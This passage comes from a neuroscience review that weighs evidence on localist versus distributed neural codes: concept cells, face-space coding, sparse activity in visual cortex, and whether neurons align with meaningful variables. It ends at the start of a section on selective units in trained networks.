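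The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. A hypothetical cell might fire 20 spikes a second to a bee, 15 to a wasp, 8 to a beetle and none to a teapot. Three photographs of the same bee might all produce 20 spikes a second, so the cell would look binary in an experiment that varied only the photograph. It would also look binary in a screening session with a hundred assorted pictures if the bee were the only insect. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* makes this criticism of earlier studies. Its own pictures came from narrow categories such as insects and clothes, and some units gave graded responses to them.

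Tuning curves over meaning are evidence against all-or-none cells but not against localist codes in general, since Page's localist units also respond in degrees. Where the curves peak matters more. On a localist account, every familiar thing should have at least one cell that responds more strongly to it than to anything else. If the peaks are scattered over the space of meanings, with no special relation to particular things, the combination of active cells would identify each thing, as in coarse coding. The closed-loop study also found that continuous measures of meaning described the population's activity better than categories did. This fits coarse coding well, but a population of graded localist units could produce the same result.

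### Cells for regions of face space

A cell may also respond to several people because they look alike. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of 1,577 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus that fired often enough to analyse, 155 were selective for identity, with 53 responding to one person and 102 to several.

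The researchers then used an artificial network trained to recognise faces to arrange the photographs on a map, with similar-looking faces close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the people the neuron responded to fell in a single region covering roughly 2 to 10% of the map. Cao and colleagues call this a region-based code. In the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, other researchers have found an axis code, in which a cell's firing changes steadily along some direction in the space of faces. Few of the human cells fitted an axis code.

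Conceptual associations could not explain all of these responses. Of 62 neurons that responded to several people, visual similarity alone explained the preferences of 16, conceptual association alone explained 6, both explained 21 and neither explained 19. Cao and colleagues also tested unfamiliar faces. For 26 neurons whose regions contained some of these faces, faces inside the region produced slightly stronger responses than faces outside it.

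Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that each photograph appeared only once and that the criterion for a response was weak, so many of the responses could be false positives. This concern is serious because the initial test for identity had a 5% threshold, which about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would pass by chance, half the number that Cao and colleagues reported. However, the test used ten photographs of each celebrity, so it did not depend on a single trial per person. False positives also would not explain why the regions predicted responses to new faces.

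They also argue that the responses came too late to be perceptual, since cells selective for one person took 438 milliseconds to respond. But the cells with regions on the map responded earlier, at 264 milliseconds, and Cao and colleagues suggest that these cells are a step between visual features and the identities of particular people. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* reports a region-based code for objects in general, based on 3,173 neurons.

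If these findings hold up, they favour a distributed code for at least part of the population. The regions resemble the overlapping zones in Hinton and colleagues' coarse coding. A cell that responds to any face in its region, familiar or not, does not represent one person as Page's and Bowers's theories require. But a localist system could use such cells as input to its person-specific cells, and the order in which the two kinds of cell respond is consistent with that.

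### Characters in a film

In an experiment closer to ordinary life than showing people one at a time on a blank screen, 29 patients watched all of the film *500 Days of Summer* while researchers recorded 2,286 neurons, mostly in the medial temporal lobe. Few neurons responded consistently when a character appeared. Only 46 met the criterion for the main female character, Summer, and for almost every neuron the researchers tested individually, its activity alone was not enough to predict whether she was on screen.

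The researchers then trained an artificial network to detect her from the activity of all the neurons together. The network scored about 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the responsive neurons hardly lowered the score, while using only those neurons lowered it considerably. Detecting cuts between camera angles, however, relied heavily on responsive neurons. About half of the neurons in the parahippocampal cortex responded to cuts.

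This seems to be strong evidence that a distributed code represents characters, but it has several weaknesses. Unresponsive neurons far outnumbered responsive ones, and when the researchers compared the responsive neurons with an equal number from the whole population, the responsive neurons did better. The decoder could also have used anything that often appeared with Summer, such as certain settings, rather than her identity. Slow changes over the film were a particular problem. The score was 0.99 when neighbouring moments could appear in both the training and test data, and it fell to 0.31 only when the researchers left 32-second gaps between the two sets.

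The choice of film matters most for the dispute about concept cells. The researchers chose it because its actors were relatively unknown to German audiences, and most of the patients had never seen them. Concept cells respond mainly to familiar people, and both Page and Bowers predict dedicated units only for familiar things. The experiment therefore shows that cells without obvious preferences can carry information about new characters, but it does not test whether familiar people have cells of their own. That would require a film about people the patients already knew well.

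## Does visual cortex use a sparse code?

Supporters of sparse coding claim that few cells in primary visual cortex respond strongly at any one time, that the cortex developed its filters because they allow sparse descriptions, and that its cells compete to describe each image. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, activity could be sparse without any competition if each cell simply responds to something rare.

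The resemblance between learned filters and simple cells mainly concerns the second claim, and it is weak evidence because other objectives give similar results. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* acknowledges that reducing redundancy and maximising information have both had some success in predicting how real neurons behave. Training a network to classify images can also lead to a good match. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) took the first layer of an artificial network trained to label photographs and fine-tuned it on recordings from monkeys. For 443 of 453 cells, its predictions correlated above 0.4 with the average responses to new images. The fine-tuning helped, so this doesn't show that classification alone produces the right filters, but it does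 show that a good match doesn't require a sparseness penalty.

Animals raised with abnormal visual input provide a harder test, because a model has to predict how their cells will differ from normal ones. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, applied three sparse coding models to six kinds of abnormal rearing. All three models reproduced the changes experimenters had observed in every condition. This is good evidence that the cortex adapts its filters to its input, but it would favour sparseness only if models with other objectives failed the same test.

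### Stimulating the area around the receptive field

A cell's receptive field is the region in which a stimulus can make it fire. Stimuli just outside this region don't make the cell fire by themselves, but they can change its response to what is inside. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, tested how these surrounding stimuli affect sparseness by recording 61 cells in two awake macaques. Their movies imitated what reaches a cell as a monkey looks around a photograph, jumping to a new spot about three times a second. The visible patch was one to four times as wide as the receptive field.

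They measured lifetime sparseness by rescaling the Treves–Rolls measure. If A is a cell's Treves–Rolls value and n is the number of movie frames, then

S = (1 − A) / (1 − 1/n).

S is 0% for a cell that responds equally to every frame and 100% for a cell that responds to only one. For the population, they calculated the kurtosis of all the cells' responses together.

| Width of patch, in receptive fields | Average lifetime sparseness (S) | Kurtosis of pooled responses |
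| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 10.2 |

Wider patches also made different cells' responses less alike. Some of the sparseness came from brief bursts of firing after each jump. When Vinje and Gallant averaged the responses over each pause between jumps, S was lower but still rose from 23% to 45% as the patches widened. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* reports that wider scenes increase sparseness in cats too, though perhaps only in excitatory cells.

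One of Vinje and Gallant's control experiments fits the theory less well. In 22 cells, random sequences of gratings produced about as much sparseness as the natural movies did, but the theory predicts sparse activity for natural scenes in particular. Vinje and Gallant suggest that the oriented patterns in both kinds of stimulus may be responsible.

S can also increase without competition. Suppose a cell fires 10, 10, 10 and 30 spikes to four frames, which gives an S of 33%. If a wider patch removes eight spikes from every response, leaving 2, 2, 2 and 22, S rises to 81%, whereas halving every response would leave it at 33%. Uniform subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because the wider patches sometimes increased firing. But suppression was about 4.5 times as common as excitation, so subtraction may account for much of the effect.

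### Imaging a thousand cells at once

Vinje and Gallant had to combine cells from different sessions to estimate the population's response. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, measured this response directly in two awake macaques. They used a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside a cell, as it does when the cell fires. They imaged 1,225 cells in one monkey and 982 in the other, all in an upper layer of primary visual cortex, while showing 2,250 natural images three times each.

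A cell counted as strongly active if its response was more than half of its own largest response. By this standard, an average image strongly activated six cells in the first monkey and about four in the second, or between 0.4% and 0.5% of the cells.

These few strong responses were very informative. A decoder using all the responses identified which of the 2,250 images a monkey had seen with 54% accuracy for one animal and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, its accuracy was still 28% and 21%. But it needed the strongest 30 to 40% to get close to its accuracy with all of them, so the weaker responses also carried information.

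### How the measure and the sample change the answer

A sparseness of 62% in one experiment and 0.5% in the other are on different scales. A cell whose responses follow an exponential distribution, in which weak responses are common and stronger ones are steadily rarer, would have an S of 50%. Its score on Tang and colleagues' measure, the percentage of responses that exceed half the maximum, would depend on the number of images, because a larger set is likely to produce a larger maximum. The score would be about 7.5% with 100 images and about 1.6% with 2,250. Tang and colleagues describe their result as a tenfold increase over earlier estimates of sparseness, but some of that increase could come from the large number of images. Their cells were still about three times as sparse as this hypothetical cell would be with 2,250 images.

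Tang and colleagues chose their measure partly because calcium imaging can miss firing below about ten spikes a second. That choice is sensible, but it means their result is mainly about strong responses, and a cell that isn't strongly active may still be firing.

Estimates of sparseness also depend on which cells are recorded. Tang and colleagues point out that cells in the upper layers are small and densely packed, so electrodes have trouble isolating them for hours at a time. Electrodes also miss silent cells, as they do in the medial temporal lobe, and may record several cells as one multi-unit. Both problems make activity look less sparse than it is. Tang and colleagues' imaging also missed silent cells, because they located cells by their responses to the images. Including cells that never responded would have made the percentages even smaller.

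The most detailed recent evidence points towards less sparse activity. Karantzas and colleagues recorded with probes that pass through the depth of the cortex, then used an artificial network fitted to each cell to predict its responses to 1.2 million images. They measured lifetime sparseness by skewness, which is 2 for an exponential distribution and higher for sparser ones. Skewness was below 2 for 315 of 443 cells in primary visual cortex and 168 of 205 in V4, a later visual area. These less sparse cells tended to fire even when the screen was blank, and images could lower their firing as well as raise it. The images that suppressed a cell most resembled each other about as much as the images that excited it most. *A Tale of Two Tails* reports similar cells in V4 and confirms the suppression with recorded responses to images designed to produce it.

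The measures explain only part of the difference from Tang and colleagues' result. If a cell's responses formed a bell curve centred on its baseline, about 4% of its responses to a set of 2,250 images would exceed half the maximum, far more than 0.5%. The upper layers may be sparser than the rest of the cortex, or the probes may have recorded mostly from active cells.

Karantzas and colleagues suggest that a population of broadly tuned cells could still be sparse if different cells are active for different images. This is possible only under some definitions of sparseness. If population sparseness is the fraction of cells active for an image, and lifetime sparseness is the fraction of images for which a cell is active, the two have the same average, so cells that are active for most images can't form a sparse population.

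The evidence for sparse activity is therefore strongest for strong responses in the upper layers. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026), a machine-learning paper, makes a broader claim, citing Vinje and Gallant as direct evidence that the brain uses sparse codes. Their data show that sparseness increases with natural stimulation, but an S of 62% is not much higher than the 50% that an exponential distribution gives, and it doesn't mean that most cells are silent.

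### A slowly decaying spectrum

Even if few cells respond strongly to each image, their responses to many images could vary in a few ways or in thousands. To investigate this, Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 cells at a time in awake mice while showing them about 2,800 natural images. They applied a form of PCA, this time to the cells' responses rather than the images. Each principal component is a pattern of activity across the cells, and its variance is how much the responses vary along that pattern. The list of variances, from largest to smallest, is called the spectrum.

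Stringer and colleagues found that the spectrum follows a power law, in which the variance of the nth component is proportional to 1/n. If the spectrum fell much faster, a few patterns would describe nearly everything the population does, and if it were flat, the cells' responses would be uncorrelated and every direction would be equally important. With 10,000 components, a 1/n spectrum would put 30% of the variance in the first ten, and about 23 or 24% in each of the next 90, the next 900 and the last 9,000. The power law persisted when the researchers removed the power law found in natural images from the stimuli, so it wasn't just inherited from the images.

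Stringer and colleagues also proved that if the variances fell more slowly than this, the code could not be smooth, so tiny changes in an image could produce large changes in the response. They concluded that the cortex represents images about as efficiently as a smooth code can.

The power law doesn't conflict with sparse activity, because rotating the axes changes how sparse a code is but not its spectrum. In the earlier PCA example, a 45-degree rotation turned one active unit into two and left the spectrum the same. The power law does conflict with the stronger idea that the cells' outputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, since such a code would have a flat spectrum. It also counts against an extreme localist code with one cell for each image. That code's spectrum would be nearly flat too, and a small change in the image could switch off one cell and switch on an unrelated one.

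The exact form of the power law is now in doubt. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that the original method is biased because noise tilts the estimated components away from the directions in which the real signal varies most. In simulations based on the mouse data, this bias made the spectrum appear to fall more slowly than it really did. When they reanalysed the recordings with a different method, the spectrum fell slowly at first and then about 20% more steeply than 1/n. If the variances were proportional to 1/n^1.2 throughout, the last 9,000 components would hold about 10% of the variance instead of the 24% they would hold under 1/n. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* had found an exponent close to one in macaques, but with the original method and only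 166 cells.

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), the published version of Pospisil and Pillow's work, adds that models of primary visual cortex predict the main components of the population response over 25% better than they predict single cells. At least in this area, some patterns across many cells are easier to characterise than individual cells.

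The purpose of the power law is also disputed. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) proved in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* that a large population can still represent its input reliably when the code isn't smooth. They explain the 1/n law as the best compromise between energy use and accuracy. An energy-saving spectrum can't show that the cells are sparsely active, even though saving energy is one of the main arguments for sparse coding.

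### Sparseness during development

If the cortex learns by making its descriptions sparser, we might expect its activity to become sparser as an animal gains visual experience. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, confirmed that this happened in a standard sparse coding model. They then analysed recordings from 15 ferrets aged between about 29 days, when their eyes open, and 151 days. Each ferret watched scenes from a film while 16 electrodes recorded from its primary visual cortex.

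Lifetime sparseness and two measures of population sparseness all fell with age (correlations between −0.65 and −0.79), the opposite of the model's trend. Activity at different electrodes also became more interdependent.

Most of the signals were multi-unit. Berkes and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the sparseness values but argue that it doesn't affect comparisons between ages. That is true only if each electrode picks up about the same number of active cells at every age. If it picks up more in older animals, the signal will look less sparse even if no individual cell has changed.

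Another objection is that the prediction doesn't apply to every sparse coding model. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* describes models that become less sparse as they learn. This can happen with Olshausen and Field's cost function because it rewards accurate reconstruction as well as sparseness. With a penalty on the coefficients' absolute values and λ = 0.2, a single unit whose dot product with an image patch is 0.1 stays silent. If learning improves the match until the dot product is 1, the unit's coefficient rises to 0.9. A network that starts with poorly matched units can therefore start almost silent and become more active as it learns.

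The ferret data rule out the idea that sparseness always increases with experience, but they don't rule out sparse coding as the learning objective. Sparse coding remains one of several plausible explanations of how the cortex gets its filters, and there isn't much evidence that favours it over the others.

### Do the cells compete?

Berkes and colleagues also tested for competition by comparing awake and anaesthetised rats. In their model, units inhibit each other through recurrent connections. When the researchers weakened these connections, several units represented the same thing at once, and sparseness fell. The anaesthetic isoflurane disrupts connections within the cortex more than visual input, so they expected it to reduce sparseness too. Instead, it increased sparseness on all three measures in 39 units from three rats.

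Anaesthesia also reduced background firing, which can raise S, as removing eight spikes from every response did. But one of the three measures counts the units above a threshold, and Berkes and colleagues chose it partly because a drop in background firing should not affect it. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that recurrent connections make the awake cortex sparser, if isoflurane has roughly the same effect as weakening the model's connections.

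Stimulating individual cells provides more direct evidence. In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, Chettih and Harvey (2019) used light to make one cell fire in awake mice viewing visual stimuli, and measured the effect on its neighbours. On average, excitatory cells suppressed other cells, and the suppression depended on what the cells responded to. This resembles Olshausen and Field's algorithm, in which units inhibit each other more strongly when their filters overlap.

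But the connections don't always suppress activity. Oldenburg, Handy and colleagues (2022) contrast this finding with a 2019 experiment by Marshel and colleagues, in which stimulating about 20 cells was enough to influence a mouse's behaviour, which suggests the same circuits can also amplify activity. *Single cell optogenetic perturbations reveal stimulus dependent network interactions* (2025) again found suppression overall, but it was weakest between nearby cells and varied with the stimulus and with how similar the cells were.

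There is thus good experimental evidence that cells compete, but not that this competition makes activity sparse. A more specific test would be to silence the cell that best matches an image. In the earlier example with three directions and the input (0.6, 0.8), only the third unit is active, with a coefficient of 0.9. Removing it makes the other two active, at 0.5 and 0.7. Sparse coding predicts that cells whose filters overlap with the silenced cell's will become active in the same way, while cells that are silent because the image doesn't contain their preferred feature will stay silent.

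## Do neurons line up with meaningful variables?

Silencing or stimulating one cell is easiest to interpret if the cell responds to something people can name. But a population can encode a variable, such as the age of a face, along any direction in its activity space. We can learn much about such variables from single neurons only if the meaningful directions tend to line up with the axes of individual neurons.

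### The same information in rotated neurons

Suppose two animals each have two neurons that respond to faces. Let x be −1 for a young face and 1 for an old one, and let y be −1 for a serious face and 1 for a smiling one. In the first animal, one neuron's firing rate changes from its baseline by x and the other's by y. In the second animal, the same activity is rotated by 45 degrees, so the changes are (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2.

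| Face | First animal's neurons | Second animal's neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| young, serious | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |
| old, serious | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| young, smiling | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| old, smiling | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

Both of the second animal's neurons look mixed. One fires most to smiling old faces and the other to smiling young ones. A readout can still recover the age exactly by subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's and dividing by √2. If the noise in the two neurons is independent and equally strong, the estimate is as precise as in the first animal. The distances between the responses to the four faces are also the same in both animals, so an analysis based only on distances can't distinguish the two.

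The rotation does affect how many connections a readout needs and what is lost when a neuron dies. A readout for age needs one connection in the first animal and two in the second. With a thousand neurons and a thousand variables, a readout from the rotated code could need a thousand connections. If the second neuron dies, the first animal loses all information about smiles but keeps age, while the second animal keeps only the sum of the two variables.

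Neurons can each line up with a variable without the code being localist for individuals. In the first animal, neither neuron stands for a particular person, and two smiling old people produce the same response.

### Axes in face space

Monkeys have several small regions in the temporal lobe, known as face patches, where most cells respond more to faces than to other things. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, analysed about 200 of these cells using pictures of human faces. They described each face by 50 features. Some gave the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, and the others described the face's texture independently of its shape. A cell's response r was approximately

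r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀ + c₀,

where each f is a feature of the face, each c is the cell's weight for that feature, and c₀ is a constant. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, the direction in face space along which its response rises steadily.

If a cell added up only two features, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, faces at (1, 0) and (−1, 1.5) would both produce a response of 0.6, however different they looked. A cell for one particular face would respond less as faces differed from it in any direction. *Simple and complex cells revisited* draws this contrast, noting that face cells have flat tuning along directions perpendicular to their preferred axis. The result favours a distributed code for the faces in the experiment, since it takes many cells to identify one of them. It doesn't settle whether cells line up with meaningful variables, because any cell that adds up features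 linearly has a preferred axis, and that axis could point in an arbitrary direction.

Bowers pointed out that the monkeys did not know the people in the pictures, so the result doesn't rule out grandmother cells for familiar faces. Tsao had also argued in an interview that a brain can't have a cell for each of the world's six billion people, but nobody needs cells for people they can't recognise.

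Rossion and Taubert (2017), in their commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, instead doubted that the cells identify individuals, because a decoder can extract information that the animal doesn't use. They pointed out that destroying the cortex around the superior temporal sulcus, where most recordings of face cells are made, has only a small effect on monkeys' recognition of individual faces. They also wanted a control, such as a similar space built from pictures of round fruit, to show what a negative result would look like. But their criticism doesn't support Bowers, since they regard the grandmother cell as a straw man.

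### Familiar faces

Tsao's group later tested familiar faces directly in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024). They showed monkeys 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces mixed with 36 faces of monkeys that the subjects knew in person or had seen daily in pictures and videos for at least a month. The researchers recorded from three face patches: AM, at the front of the inferior temporal cortex, one in the neighbouring perirhinal cortex and one in the temporal pole.

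At first, cells in AM used the same axis for familiar and unfamiliar faces, but after about 105 milliseconds the axis for familiar faces began to diverge. The same happened somewhat later in the perirhinal patch, but the effect was much weaker in the temporal pole. Among familiar faces, those in the middle of a cell's original axis often produced its strongest responses. A general increase or decrease in firing can't explain this, because it would leave the ranking of the faces unchanged. With equal numbers of faces, the new axes explained responses to familiar faces just as well as the original axes explained responses to unfamiliar ones.

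This favours a distributed code for familiar faces too, with a different set of weights, but it isn't decisive against Bowers. Suppose a localist cell's response falls with the squared distance between the face shown, f, and the cell's own face, p. That distance is |f|² − 2p·f + |p|². If all the faces are about equally far from the average face, |f|² is nearly constant, and the response is close to a linear function of f with its axis pointing towards p. Flat tuning in the perpendicular directions would distinguish an axis cell from this localist cell, but that is hard to establish from 36 faces when the axis is defined by 20 features.

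The change of axis also makes the cells harder to label. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports a similar switch between faces and other objects. Face cells initially responded along an axis that helps detect faces, and about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, they switched to more varied axes that help tell faces apart. A cell's preferred axis for objects was unrelated to its later axis for faces. A label such as "smile cell" might therefore be accurate only for faces, and only during part of the response.

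### Do the axes have names?

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, tested alignment more directly. They trained an artificial network called a β-VAE, which reduces a picture to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. A penalty of strength β encourages the numbers to vary independently. After training on 2,100 faces, a typical network used 11 numbers. Changing one of them while holding the rest fixed altered a feature of the reconstructed face such as hairstyle, age or smile.

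The researchers compared these numbers with the responses of 159 neurons in AM to the same faces. They predicted each neuron's firing from a weighted sum of the network's numbers and gave the neuron a high alignment score if one weight dominated. The networks' scores matched those obtained by comparing small samples of the real neurons with the whole set. Other models, including PCA, ICA and a network trained to recognise faces, scored lower.

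Their most relevant control replaced the neurons with linear combinations of the recorded responses. The networks' alignment scores fell almost to those of a random baseline. Individual neurons therefore matched individual factors much better than mixtures of the same neurons did, which would be surprising if the neurons' axes were arbitrary. Across 400 networks, those that separated the factors more cleanly also matched the neurons better (correlation of 0.96).

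This is good evidence for alignment in one face patch, but "meaningful" slightly overstates how interpretable some of the factors are. When 300 people chose a label for each factor from 17 options, an average of 32% agreed on the most popular label, compared with 12% by chance. Agreement on individual factors ranged from 11% to 71%, so only some had an obvious name.

The result also shows how much a cell's apparent selectivity depends on the variables used to describe it. A face cell can look like a mixture of many features when described with Chang and Tsao's 50 hand-designed ones, but a cell in the same patch may line up with a single factor from a learned set.

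Experiments with edited faces also suggest fairly simple tuning. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of different monkeys in realistic pictures. Neurons in AM and a neighbouring patch responded mostly to individual parts and very little to particular combinations. In the human fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* found axis coding in 41% of visually responsive recording channels on the left and 44% on the right. One channel's axis ran from natural to artificial objects. These findings favour specialised tuning to properties over random mixing, but they don't support the idea of cells dedicated to individuals.

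### Do neurons come in types?

Researchers can also look for specialised neurons without naming the variables first. They treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the conditions of an experiment. If there are distinct types of neuron, the points should form clusters. Mixed-selectivity neurons can also form clusters if many of them share the same mixture. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, call this categorical mixing and distinguish it from category-free mixing, which produces no clusters.

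Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats that judged the rate of flashes and clicks. They represented each neuron's responses as a vector and measured the angles between each vector and its nearest neighbours. If the neurons fell into distinct types, these angles should be smaller than they would be for randomly directed vectors. They were not, which favours category-free mixing.

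Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in judging value, while rats made choices based on smells and expected rewards. Their test corrected a weakness in the earlier one. If a cloud of points is stretched in one direction, neighbouring arrows have smaller angles between them even without clusters. They therefore compared their neurons with a random cloud stretched in the same way, and the neighbours were still unusually close. They then found groups of neurons whose responses each matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence. These results favour both distinct types and alignment with meaningful variables.

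Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) developed another test in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*. It compares two ways of grouping neurons, one by the similarity of their responses, without using any task variables, and the other by the variables they encode. If neurons come in types that correspond to the variables, the two groupings should agree more than they would by chance. They too concluded that coding in the orbitofrontal cortex is categorical.

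### A survey of the mouse cortex

These experiments differed in species, brain area and task. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed most of these differences by analysing 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, all recorded during one task. The mice turned a wheel to move a picture to the centre of a screen, and for blocks of trials the picture appeared more often on one side. The researchers estimated how strongly each neuron's firing depended on eight variables, including the picture's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the type of block and whisker movements.

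They divided each region's neurons into clusters and calculated a silhouette score, which is high when neurons are closer to members of their own cluster than to other clusters. They then did the same with random neurons drawn from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data. They needed this comparison because the procedure finds apparent clusters even in random data.

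Only three regions scored significantly higher than the random clouds, all in primary sensory cortex (one visual, one auditory and one for touch). Clustering weakened from sensory regions towards regions associated with cognition (a correlation of −0.63 with position in the hierarchy). When the researchers pooled neurons from several regions that had no clusters of their own, they sometimes found clusters in the combined population, so regions can specialise even if the neurons within them don't fall into types.

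This strongly favours category-free mixing in most of the mouse cortex, at least during this task. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, which announced the study's publication in *Nature* in 2026, Stefano Fusi calls specialised neurons "the exceptions". In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, his colleague Liam Paninski attributes the earlier evidence of types to the use of single electrodes, which can miss quieter neurons with broader responses.

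But that explanation doesn't account for all the evidence. In *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022) analysed 20,000 neurons from one part of the mouse frontal cortex and found response profiles that recurred across mice. Different populations represented the stimulus, choice and action. The multi-region mouse survey had an average of about 320 neurons per region before it excluded those with weak responses to the task, so it could more easily have missed small or overlapping groups. Its task may also have been too simple to reveal some groups.

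Neurons can also align with a variable without forming clusters, or the reverse. If every neuron in a region responded only to the picture's contrast, some strongly and some weakly, they would form a single stretched cloud. The test would find no clusters, though every neuron would be perfectly aligned with contrast. If a region instead had two tight groups, one responding to contrast plus choice and the other to contrast minus choice, the test would find two types, though every neuron would be mixed. The clusters found in primary visual cortex were partly like this, since they depended on block, whisker movement, contrast and choice. The survey is therefore better evidence about whether neurons come in types than about whether they line up with particular variables.

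For some purposes, it may not matter whether neurons line up with meaningful variables. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described how decision signals differ between layers of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, assuming that each neuron encodes one variable. They later repeated the analysis without that assumption and found that their account of the layers didn't depend on it.

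### Geometry that supports generalisation and separation

When neurons mix variables, a readout can separate many combinations of conditions, but what it learns in one context may not carry over to another. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre-frontal cortex* (2019, with full results published in 2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues studied how far a population of neurons can avoid this trade-off. Monkeys learned which action to take for each of four pictures and whether that action would earn a reward. The rules switched between two contexts without a signal, so the monkeys had to infer the current context.

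To measure generalisation, the researchers trained a linear decoder on some conditions and tested it on others. For example, a decoder might be trained to tell the two contexts apart using some of the pictures, then tested on the remaining pictures. To measure separation, they tested how well linear decoders could learn the 35 ways to divide the eight combinations of picture and context into two equal groups. Populations in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex represented several variables in a form that generalised, and linear decoders could still learn many of the other divisions.

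A population can do both if its nonlinear mixing is fairly weak, as in the earlier example of the mouse.

Courellis and colleagues (2024) found a similar arrangement in patients with implanted electrodes, who also had to infer a hidden context (*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*). Only the hippocampus represented several task variables in a form that generalised, and only after patients had learned to make the inference, whether by trial and error or from spoken instructions. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from the human hippocampus during a pursuit game (*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*). Individual neurons responded to mixtures of the player's position, the positions of prey and predators, and gaze direction, while the population's geometry supported generalisation.

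These results favour structured population codes over completely random mixing, but they don't show whether neurons line up with variables. In the rotated example, changing a face from young to old changes the second animal's activity by (1.41, −1.41), whether the face is serious or smiling. A readout that learns age from serious faces therefore works for smiling ones, even though both neurons are mixed. Generalisation requires these changes in activity to be parallel, and any rotation keeps them parallel.

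In the mouse survey, linear readouts could make over 90% of the classifications tested in every region, including those with clusters, so separation is possible even when neurons fall into types. The variance of the activity was spread over more dimensions in regions with less clustering, as expected, because neurons with identical responses add no dimensions. But a readout can use even dimensions with little variance if the noise is low enough.

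### Axes that different brains share

If the axes of a neural population were arbitrary, we would not expect different individuals to share them. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, used this idea to test for alignment without choosing any variables. The method pairs each unit in one system with the unit in another whose responses correlate most strongly with its own, as de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. It then measures the correlation between the paired units on new stimuli, and repeats the procedure after randomly rotating one system's axes.

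If two animals both had the unrotated neurons for age and smiling, the average correlation would be 1. Rotating one animal's activity by 45 degrees would lower it to 0.71, although a linear readout would still work perfectly. A fall in the correlation shows that the original axes are special in some way that the distances between stimuli don't capture.

Khosla and colleagues found consistent axes across individuals, across artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. They report that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the wiring needed to read them, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. De Varda and colleagues, who applied the method to language models, note that sensory cortex and vision networks come much closer to the best possible alignment than language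 models do.

This favours the view that the tuning of individual units matters, and counts against treating a sensory population as a set of interchangeable mixtures. However, some of this evidence comes from brain scans, where each measurement combines the activity of many neurons. Agreement between scans shows that similar responses occur together in the same patch of cortex, but the neurons within it could still vary a great deal. Shared axes also need not be meaningful to people. If every animal had the rotated neurons, their axes would agree perfectly, but each neuron would still mix age with smiling.

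*Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (2026) argues instead that principal components are the natural units of description. As a network learns, its most important components emerge first, while individual neurons show no comparable order. This order is a good reason to describe learning in terms of components, but it doesn't explain why neurons in different systems develop similar tuning. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that this happens because hard tasks allow so few solutions that systems which solve them tend to arrive at the same axes.

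## When do trained networks develop selective units?

Artificial networks allow tests that are impossible in a brain. Researchers can record every unit's response to every input, delete any unit, and retrain the same network on a different task. Both sides of the debate over localist coding have used such networks as evidence. If training a network on a task produces localist units that nobody designed, those units probably have some advantage for that task.

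### Two words at once

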